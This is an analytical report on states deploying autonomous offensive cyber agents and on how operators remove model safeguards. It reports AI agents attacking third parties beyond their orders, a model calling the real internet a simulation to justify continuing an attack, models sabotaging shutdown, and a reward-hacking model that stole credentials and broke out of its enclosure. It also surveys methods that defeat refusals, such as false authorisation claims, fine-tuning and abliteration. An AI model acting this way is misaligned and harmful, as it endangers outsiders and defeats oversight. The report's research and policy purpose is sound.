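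These agents seem to have been better at checking their own work than Claude was in 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), they discarded seven false leads. They also estimated a 99% chance that one route into internal systems would work, and it then worked for 84 of the 85 accounts. Checking results by hand slowed the 2025 campaign. If agents no longer need those checks, operators have one less reason to stay closely involved.

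It is unclear whether the agents in Taiwan stayed within their orders. Besides the government systems, the operation reached suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld writes that the system itself moved on to them instead of stopping at its primary targets, while Tom's Hardware writes that the attackers expanded their activity. The expansion was a scope violation if the operators had asked only for personnel records, but not if they ordered it or had told the agents to collect whatever they could. Neither account quotes the orders or mentions any attempt to restrain the agents. A broader order leaves an agent fewer ways to violate it, but whether the agents violated theirs made little difference to the energy companies.

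Other reports provide less evidence. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a second China-linked espionage campaign that built commercial models into its core attack process. Axios mentions that Google had seen Russian military hackers using AI to write malware scripts to use against Ukraine, but those hackers were using AI as an assistant, not delegating the work to an agent.

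The US cyber strategy that the White House released on 6 March 2026 promises to adopt agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security takes this to include offensive disruption. As a policy statement, the strategy provides no evidence on whether agents follow their orders.

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was turning to Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive work. Summaries of the report differ on how far this had gone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* states that the agency was already using the model in offensive operations. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) states that the agency had used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's systems for vulnerabilities, and was now exploring offensive uses. Curry adds that it was unclear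 whether any live operation involved the model.

Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder says it was unclear whether the engineers took part in active operations. Neither summary covers how much Mythos may do without a person's approval, or whether it has ever exceeded its instructions.

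There is no confirmed case here of a state's agent disobeying its operator, but this is weak evidence that it has not happened. Victims can see what an agent did but not what its operator told it to do. The operator knows both and has strong reason to keep quiet.

### Why a state may accept the risk of an overrun

A state that understands these risks may still decide to go ahead, because much of the harm would fall on others. A simple model shows how this works. Let V be the state's gain from using an agent. Let p be the probability of an overrun, meaning that the agent goes beyond its orders and does serious damage, and let H be the cost of that damage. Finally, let s be the share of H that the state itself bears. A state that considers only its own interests will deploy the agent if

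V > psH

The expected harm to everyone is pH. Whenever s is below 1, this is more than the state takes into account.

Suppose that V is $50 million, p is 0.02, H is $10 billion and s is 0.1. These inputs are illustrative. H matches the rough official estimate for NotPetya, but there is no public basis for estimating p. The state expects to bear 0.02 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $20 million. That is less than $50 million, so it deploys the agent. The total expected harm is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. The state therefore has an expected net gain of $30 million, and everyone else has an expected loss of $180 million.

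With these numbers the state would deploy any agent with less than a 5% chance of an overrun. If it had to bear all the harm, it would insist on less than 0.5%. It also has too little reason to pay for precautions. If another month of testing would halve p, it would reduce the expected total harm by $100 million but save the state only $10 million, so the state would skip the testing if the delay cost it more than $10 million.

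The risk of an overrun grows with the number of operations. If each operation has a 2% chance of an overrun, independently of the others, then 35 operations carry a slightly more than even chance of at least one overrun, even though each operation looks worthwhile to the state. War can also raise V, the operation's value to the state. If stopping cargo for three days were worth $500 million to State A, it would deploy the agent even if it had to bear all the harm itself.

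The model leaves out the intended damage to the port. It also compares using an agent with doing nothing, but a state may be able to use its own hackers or fixed code instead. In that case, V should be the extra gain from using the agent and p the extra risk, which may be small if the alternative is something like NotPetya. The state also acts on its own estimate of p, which will be too low if its agents misreport what they do.

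Retaliation is the most obvious thing that raises s. Lohn notes that a state could respond to an attack on its infrastructure by bombing the attacker, but most responses have been restrained and stayed within cyberspace. The fear of retaliation did not prevent WannaCry or NotPetya. Lohn thinks that more frequent or more damaging attacks could bring a stronger response. Victims can retaliate only if they can identify the attacker, so a state that uses agents to hide its role also lowers its own s.

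The share s probably also depends on the size of the harm. Hospital outages in State C might bring a diplomatic protest, while $10 billion in damage might bring sanctions or military force. Just Security describes a worse case in which an agent spreads too far, or seems to be attacking a rival's nuclear command systems, and sets off a crisis between nuclear powers. State A's losses could then exceed the damage the agent did directly, which would put s above 1. Retaliation therefore deters catastrophes better than it deters moderate overruns like the one in the port scenario.

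A state may also damage its own networks. The same operating systems, cloud services and code libraries are used almost everywhere, so an agent that exploits a flaw in one of them could harm companies at home, much as NotPetya hit Rosneft. Lohn thinks this shared exposure could grow if a few AI systems write much of the world's software, or shrink if developers instruct those systems to vary their methods. States whose economies depend heavily on shared software have more to lose than isolated ones. An enemy could also copy an agent left on a foreign network and use it against the state that built it, as happened with the NSA's stolen exploit.

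The people who make the decision may not face the same consequences as their country. A cyber commander gets the credit for closing a port, while other ministries deal with the sanctions that follow. Private contractors, which a US memorandum of August 2026 covers, could lose their contracts or go bankrupt after an overrun, but most could never pay for $10 billion in damage.

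## How safeguards fail when an operator modifies the system

Once State A has decided to use an agent against the port, it needs a model that will carry out the attack. Many commercial models refuse such requests, and the companies that run these models try to detect customers who make them. An operator can get around both obstacles. The safeguards it loses by doing so depend on where each one is implemented and who can change it.

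### Three layers of safeguards

The innermost layer is the set of dispositions that developers train into a model, such as refusing to write malware. These dispositions are part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can change them. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models they host, so those customers can change the dispositions without having a copy of the weights.

Refusal seems to be an especially shallow disposition. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that a model's answers to harmful requests resemble one another more than its answers to ordinary requests do. Its answers to harmful requests also depend on little in the request beyond a rough signal that it is harmful. The paper infers that models learn refusal as a special case, separate from their broader command of language. If so, that would explain why people can easily remove refusals and leave most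 of a model's other abilities intact.

The provider, the company that runs the model for its customers, maintains the second layer of safeguards by filtering requests and answers and monitoring accounts. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that customers can use a closed model only on infrastructure that the provider controls. Only the provider can switch this layer off, but an operator can avoid it by moving to a model that runs elsewhere. No outside party can then notice the operation and end it.

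An outside AI provider can help stop misuse, but often only after harm has been done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic disrupted the operation, but its investigation found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations and taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, a criminal spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim, so the person giving the instructions was not the account's owner.

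The outer layer of safeguards is the harness and the network. Because the harness carries out the model's requests to use tools, it can block an action regardless of the model's training. *The Law of Stop* (2026) applies this to stop orders. A model weighs an instruction to stop against other considerations and may resist it, but its resistance has no effect until a program executes its output. Withdrawing the agent's passwords or cutting its connection does not require the model's cooperation.

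The operator usually controls the harness. If it loosens the harness's restrictions, it may lose its list of permitted targets, its logs and its most dependable way of stopping the agent, so it has good reason to keep all three. But it can't keep every limit on an agent that has to reach State B's network, and the remaining limits cover only the machines and accounts that the operator controls.

### False claims of authorised testing

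The simplest modification changes only what the operator tells the model. Security firms attack their clients' systems with permission to find weaknesses, and an attacker can pretend to be one of these firms, as the attackers in the Taiwan case did. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) relays a similar case from the security firm TrendAI, in which an agent working for a pro-Chinese group accepted that its operation was an authorised test, then mapped the target network and collected credentials across it.

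For *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Changing the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, with the technical content unchanged, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Each test was a single question, so a persistent user would probably get more help. The requests were not about hacking, where the size of the effect could be different.

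Claims of authority can also lead an agent to break rules that the operator wants it to follow. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) gave agents security rules and then put the agents under different kinds of pressure. A claim that an executive had given permission was the most effective, reducing compliance by nearly 49% on average. Agents skipped audit logs, bypassed two-factor authentication or exported sensitive data without encryption. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so current models may be harder to persuade.

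A false authorisation also misleads the model about who has consented. If State A tells its agent that the owner of the network has agreed to a test, the agent has less reason to check whether a server belongs to someone else. Anthropic (2026) replayed parts of a real incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked an outside company. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. A false authorisation suggests the opposite, so it may remove the caution that would have protected the hospitals.

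### Official access with the filters off

A state may not need to deceive a developer to get a model without safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled for a joint evaluation. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that this reduced refusals and let the testers measure the models' full capabilities. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions of their models for such tests, without the training against harmful behaviour. A cyber command could ask for similar access for its operations.

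If the company still hosts the model, it may be able to monitor what the state does with it. But switching off the filters removes protection from third parties as well as from the target. For example, an operator that wants to use the model to attack a port must first remove the filter that blocks cyberattacks, and that filter would also have blocked an attack on a company that supplies hospitals.

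The incidents that Anthropic investigated support this. Its models attacked real companies during tests run without cyber filters, as is normal for such tests. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents. Presumably the filters would also have blocked much of the intended exercise, which is why testers turn them off.

### Fine-tuning

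Researchers have known since 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for a few dollars at most. They also found that training on harmless data weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. In the same year, Lermen and colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%, using a single graphics card and less than $200. Cost has therefore not been a serious obstacle for some time, even for an individual.

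An operator may weaken a model's refusals without trying to. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained several models on harmless agent tasks, such as using websites. The training made the models better at these tasks, raising one model's success at web tasks by 20%, but it also made them more likely to complete harmful tasks. The same happened when closed models were fine-tuned.

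The side effect can be small. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on cybersecurity data raised the average success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards from 18.8% to 21.7%. Fine-tuning on harmless general data raised it to 20.4%, so slightly more than half of the increase appeared without cybersecurity material. If State A trains a model to be a better hacker, it should expect the model to refuse fewer requests, but it can't infer how many fewer from published results on other models.

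When an operator fine-tunes a model through a company's service, the model changes, but the company can keep its filters and monitoring in place.

### Open-weight models on the operator's own machines

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines controls every layer of the system. Il Foglio reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has installed models locally, where nobody else can read the prompts.

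A provider cannot enforce its filters on an open-weight model, but the model's training can still make it refuse requests until someone alters it, and some holders never will. The security writer Bruce Schneier therefore overstates the case when he argues that a free and open model cannot have guardrails at all (Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). Still, such training hardly hinders a determined operator. Hadley tested two publicly available models whose safety training other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

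Some open-weight models will attempt cyberattacks without being modified. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 was less capable than its closed competitors. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An operator that chose Kimi K3 in July 2026 therefore had a less capable model but could use it without supervision.

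Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Hadley calls this size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, and a government could easily overcome it.

### Attempts to make safeguards survive tampering

Developers cannot monitor open-weight models after release, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist alteration. One well-known method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its refusals survive them. Other methods try to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. Papers on these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

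Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built a common test to settle such disagreements. They subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences, to nine kinds of tampering. They tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method, as a serious attacker would. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any version that lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but has become much less capable is of little use to an attacker.

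At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. The worst-case harm score was above 0.74 for every model and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. A developer is unlikely to release a model this damaged.

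Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without making the model less capable. A few did well against a deliberately weak attack. One of these, Booster, cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned the defence for that attack, but a full-strength attack still raised the score to at least 0.82. Such defences might stop a customer from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, but a state has the staff and computers to keep trying.

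*A Few Steps Further* (2026) also reports that defences erode as hostile training continues, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat them. Young (2026) compared older and newer releases from several model families in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that the newer ones were not always harder to strip of refusals. Young gave every removal method the same limited search, so a more extensive search might also succeed on the models that kept their refusals.

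Researchers have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of models with defences added after training, and filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

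Data filtering would be harder to apply to hacking. Finding and repairing software faults takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them, so a developer could not filter out the second skill without damaging the first. An agent with internet access could also look up whatever had been filtered out. A state that trains its own model decides what goes into the training data, so it could choose not to filter.

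### Whether removing refusals weakens other protections

State A wants a model that will attack the port but leave everyone else alone and stop on command. A central claim in the scenario is that removing the model's refusals also damages these other protections. The claim has two versions, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

In the first version, one safeguard did both jobs. The model refused all cyberattacks, including attacks on hospitals. Once the operator removes that refusal, the hospitals lose their protection. The operator then has to replace the general prohibition with specific ones, but it can write those only for third parties it has thought of, and nobody in State A's cyber command has thought of the hospitals.

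The second version is that removing refusals also damages separate dispositions, such as staying within stated limits or obeying a stop order. In the closest published test, *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) altered small open-weight models to help with legitimate security work, then checked whether the models also complied with harmful requests outside that work. The table gives the models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

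| Version of the model | Security work | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Refusals removed by a simple edit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Refusals removed by a more selective edit | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Trained on security tasks only | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The simple edit made the models much more willing to help with other kinds of harm and barely improved their work on the task. Training on the task itself improved that work a great deal and made the models only slightly more willing to help with other harms. A version trained to stop refusing while keeping its general abilities fell in between, with harmful compliance of 0.27. An operator could therefore avoid most of the damage by choosing its method well.

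These results are fragile because the study used only ten harmful requests, and its main comparison covered three models. The scores are consistent with 30 answers per version. If that is the number, the rise from 0.10 to 0.47 is an increase from 3 answers to 14, and the gap between 0.10 and 0.13 is a single answer. The models were also very small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters.

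Isaac and Gervais measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas a scope violation is something an agent does without being asked. A model could become more compliant and still stay within its orders. It might even become easier to stop, because ignoring a stop order is a kind of refusal.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) provides better evidence that removing refusals changes unrelated behaviour. The study compared two open-weight models with versions that a third party had edited to remove refusals. Each version made 5,400 predictions about whether a Polish share would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. When asked to argue against their own predictions, they used fewer words expressing uncertainty.

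After the edit, one model's reported confidence fell slightly and the other's rose considerably. An operator therefore can't assume that an edit that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another. A more confident agent might be less likely to check who owns a server, but the study did not test whether the edit would affect an agent's choice of targets. Its models predicted share prices, a task with no limits they had to respect.

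Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to act against the organisation it works for. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial records of tool use, then tested it in a fictional company where it could leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. After training on records with harmful actions, it leaked in about 24%, and removing those actions from the training records made no meaningful difference. Training on records that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, while training on a separate tool-use dataset raised it only to 7.3%.

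An operator would want to keep its secrets, so this before-and-after test measures the right kind of protection. But the training was not designed to remove refusals, and the paper concludes that the misbehaviour would appear only in specific settings. In other experiments, training on a narrow harmful task changed behaviour broadly, which is a separate way the second version of the claim could be true.

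A modified model may also be more likely to follow other people's instructions. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) found that fine-tuning on cybersecurity data made models more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. State B's defenders could plant such instructions on their network. If the agent followed them, State A would lose some control of it, even though the agent would still be following instructions.

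The evidence is thinnest on whether modified models still obey stop orders. No published study appears to have given a model the same stop order before and after someone removed its refusals. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested whether seven models complied with shutdown requests during software tasks, but it left models with misaligned goals to future work. Even unmodified models may not reliably obey stop orders. *The Law of Stop* cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some unmodified models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

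The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent a list of permitted targets and a task it can complete only by going outside the list, order it to stop halfway through, and then repeat the test with its refusals removed. Until someone does this with a capable model, the first version of the claim is the one to rely on. What that version describes is enough to put the hospitals at risk, even without a change in the model's character.

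### How one modification can disable several layers

Suppose that State A's agent starts with three safeguards against attacking a third party. The model may refuse, the provider's filter may block the action, and the harness may reject the target. Each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently of one another, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

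State A now moves to an open-weight model on its own machines and removes the refusals. The filter is gone too, so only the harness remains. It misses 10% of dangerous actions, so out of 1,000, about 100 would get through instead of one. The harness works as well as before, so an inspector who tested it alone would find nothing wrong.

Suppose an agent makes 20 different attempts to get into a supplier's system, and each has the same independent chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 2% with all three safeguards in place and about 88% with only the harness.

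Real safeguards are not fully independent. A false claim of authorised testing might deceive both the model and a filter that reads the same conversation. Anthropic found a similar failure when it tested new monitors on its past incidents. In the most serious incident, the model had justified continuing its attack on the grounds that the real internet was a simulation, and the monitors accepted this justification after reading the model's reasoning.

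Disabling safeguards does less damage when they share weaknesses, because they offered much less protection in the first place. Suppose each of the three safeguards still misses 10% of dangerous actions, but half of those misses have a common cause, so 5% of all dangerous actions get past every safeguard. The combined miss rate is then slightly over 5%, about fifty times the figure for independent safeguards. Disabling two of the safeguards only doubles that rate, to 10%.

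State A could replace the safeguards it removed with a second model that still has its refusals and checks each target without taking part in the attack. The second model would have to assess the agent's actions and the evidence about the target, since the agent's account might be misleading. It might also reject the port, and then the operator would be tempted to modify the second model too.

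## How training for a narrow harmful task can change a model's wider behaviour

Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to attack a port but no better at doing so. State A's cyber command may therefore want to train the model further on examples of successful break-ins. Researchers have known since 2025 that a model trained on a narrow harmful task may start giving harmful answers on subjects that never came up in training, an effect called emergent misalignment. No published study appears to have tested whether training on real intrusion work causes it, so the evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of data.

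### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without telling the user. When the researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would do as ruler of the world, it came up with ideas such as that AI should enslave humans or that Hitler would make a good dinner guest. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that nothing in the training examples suggested these ideas.

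Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. By this measure, about 20% of the answers to eight test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues note in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a later study by some of the same researchers.

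Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests with sound code in the answers. It showed no misalignment, so ordinary fine-tuning on programming was not the cause. The amount of data also mattered, as models trained on only 500 examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

The 20% figure is probably too high. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

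Training might also lead a model to produce alarming text by damaging it. The coherence threshold removes outright nonsense, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that even a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave up to 9% misaligned answers while 95% of its answers stayed coherent. So damage doesn't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and coherence fell in all eight. The model whose behaviour worsened most, Ministral 3 14B, also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability.

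The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, training on insecure code produces the effect only in versions specialised for programming, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Domingues and colleagues found no link between the effect and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a threshold at 200 billion.

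In their tests, the models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their answers to a broader set of questions showed that they had become more discriminatory. Deception increased more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets, which would worry a cyber command that relies on its agent's own reports.

### When the user asks for the flawed code

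Betley and colleagues ran a second control that is directly relevant to State A. They kept the insecure code the same but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. They suggested that an assistant looks malicious when it plants a flaw in secret, but is only being helpful when the user has asked for one.

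State A would present its training as authorised, using examples in which an operator gives a lawful order to attack a military or economic target and an assistant carries it out. If permission were enough to prevent emergent misalignment, a state that described the work openly in its training data would face little risk from it.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the same control again and found that it could still produce misaligned answers. GPT-4.1, trained on the openly requested code, gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when they added wording like that in the training requests, saying that the user was preparing material for a class and that the purpose was legitimate. A copy trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone was not responsible. In GPT-4o the rate reached only about 0.3%, so the result also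 depends on the model.

They call this conditional misalignment, because the harmful behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. It can occur even when most of the training data is harmless. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

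This is a problem for State A because its training examples and its real orders would all include a statement that the operation was authorised. The agent would therefore operate under the conditions where conditional misalignment appears. If the cyber command tested the model only with everyday questions, the model could get a perfect score, but the command would learn very little about how the agent would behave on a mission.

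### Why the effect spreads

The leading explanation is that the model infers a general character from the examples. During its original training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely than a careful one to secretly plant a security flaw, so training on examples of this strengthens the malicious character and its other habits.

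In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into millions of separate features, to compare the activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, then strengthened or weakened features one at a time to see how the model's answers changed.

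The feature with the strongest effect responded mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that a feature tied to the normal helpful assistant had weakened in the misaligned models. Restoring it brought their misalignment below 1%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an internal pattern similar to the toxic persona exists before any harmful training.

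A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without its other behaviour changing. Soligo et al. (2026) produced this narrow result in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* by penalising wider changes during training. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned, a solution that fitted the training examples better and was more stable than the narrow one.

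*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different account, in which narrow training erodes the alignment that developers had added. But lost refusals cannot be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. So even if State A starts with a model that has no refusals, narrow harmful training could still make its wider behaviour more misaligned.

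Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject explanations based on characters. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations, and found that the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer questions. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction inside the models that transferred misalignment from one fine-tuned model to another. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the competing studies used different models and data.

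If the model infers a character from its training, the way State A describes the work during training should make a large difference to how the model behaves. If the model's behaviour depends instead on how closely a situation resembles the training data, the description may help less, and the agent would behave worst when attacking networks, which is the only thing State A wants it for. The results on conditional misalignment fit both explanations.

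### Reward hacking in realistic training

A dataset in which every answer contains a deliberate flaw is artificial. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model may make a program exit before the tests can run. This can happen without anyone intending to teach the model anything harmful.

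In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how reward hacking affects a model's wider behaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers told a model about possible hacks and trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do those other things.

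Telling the model during training that the hacking was allowed reduced its wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, although it still cheated. Strict warnings against cheating increased misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This is probably because cheating despite a ban teaches a model that it breaks rules, while cheating with permission does not. Anthropic has since begun to give such permission when it trains Claude, a method known as inoculation prompting.

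Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned unless they had permission to cheat, in which case they behaved about as well as models that never cheated. But Jose and Stastny mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues in which permission brought no measurable benefit. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

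Permission also has to come at the right time to prevent wider misalignment. Before some models learned to reward hack, Jose and Stastny trained them on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. These models then described it favourably when asked, but after learning to do it they became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. State A could not rely on teaching its model in advance that cyber operations are legitimate to prevent this effect.

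Anthropic also gave permission only during training and left it out of the later tests, while State A's agent would receive its authorisation again with every order. Dubiński and colleagues found that repeating a permission used in training can trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that explained the behaviour. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, even though training the model on its own earlier answers had weakened the effect.

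### From harmful answers to harmful actions

A model that says AI should rule the world harms nobody by saying it, and may still carry out its tasks properly. A model can also seem safe in conversation but misbehave when it carries out tasks. After Anthropic gave its cheating models ordinary safety training, misalignment disappeared in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

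The best evidence on long tasks comes from Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew allowed cheating, then put it through simulated cyber tests. In one, they told the model it had access to the real internet but that nothing outside the test was a permitted target. It attacked a third party's systems anyway, after describing them as real. In other simulations, it stole credentials and broke out of its enclosure to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

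This is much closer to State A's problem than an offensive answer about dinner guests, because the model crossed a stated limit and harmed an outsider to finish its task. Qi and colleagues also found that the model seemed well aligned in settings without a grader, and they saw no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. Standard tests would therefore have missed the problem. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

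The experiment has limits. The attacks were simulated, and the published summary describes one trained model. That model learned to get the reward by any available route, but Qi and colleagues did not train it on harmful data of the kind Betley used.

State A could teach its agent the same lesson without noticing. A natural way to train a hacking agent is to let it practise on copies of networks and reward it for disabling the target. If the reward doesn't depend on how the agent reaches the target, going through a supplier is rewarded as much as attacking directly. The agent would then learn to commit scope violations from this training, even if its general character did not change.

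### Remedies an operator could try

A cyber command that knew about emergent misalignment could take some simple precautions, such as stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. But they checked this with ordinary prompts. Under hostile prompts, one of the models they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

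Further training on good examples can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by training the model on 120 examples of secure code. This also made the model less likely to write insecure code, a drawback for an operator who wanted to keep that skill. Correct health advice worked nearly as well and removed less of the skill. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Their GPT-4o model then passed the usual tests, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the coding data. That rate is very low, but an agent on a long operation makes many decisions, and nobody has worked out how the rate of misaligned answers translates into a rate of misaligned actions.

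Giving the model good values beforehand seems to be a weak defence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose original training data included extra text about well-behaved AI became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, as models without that text did. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. The rules slowed the change, but after 120 training steps the model answered such requests about as often as a version that had never learned them.

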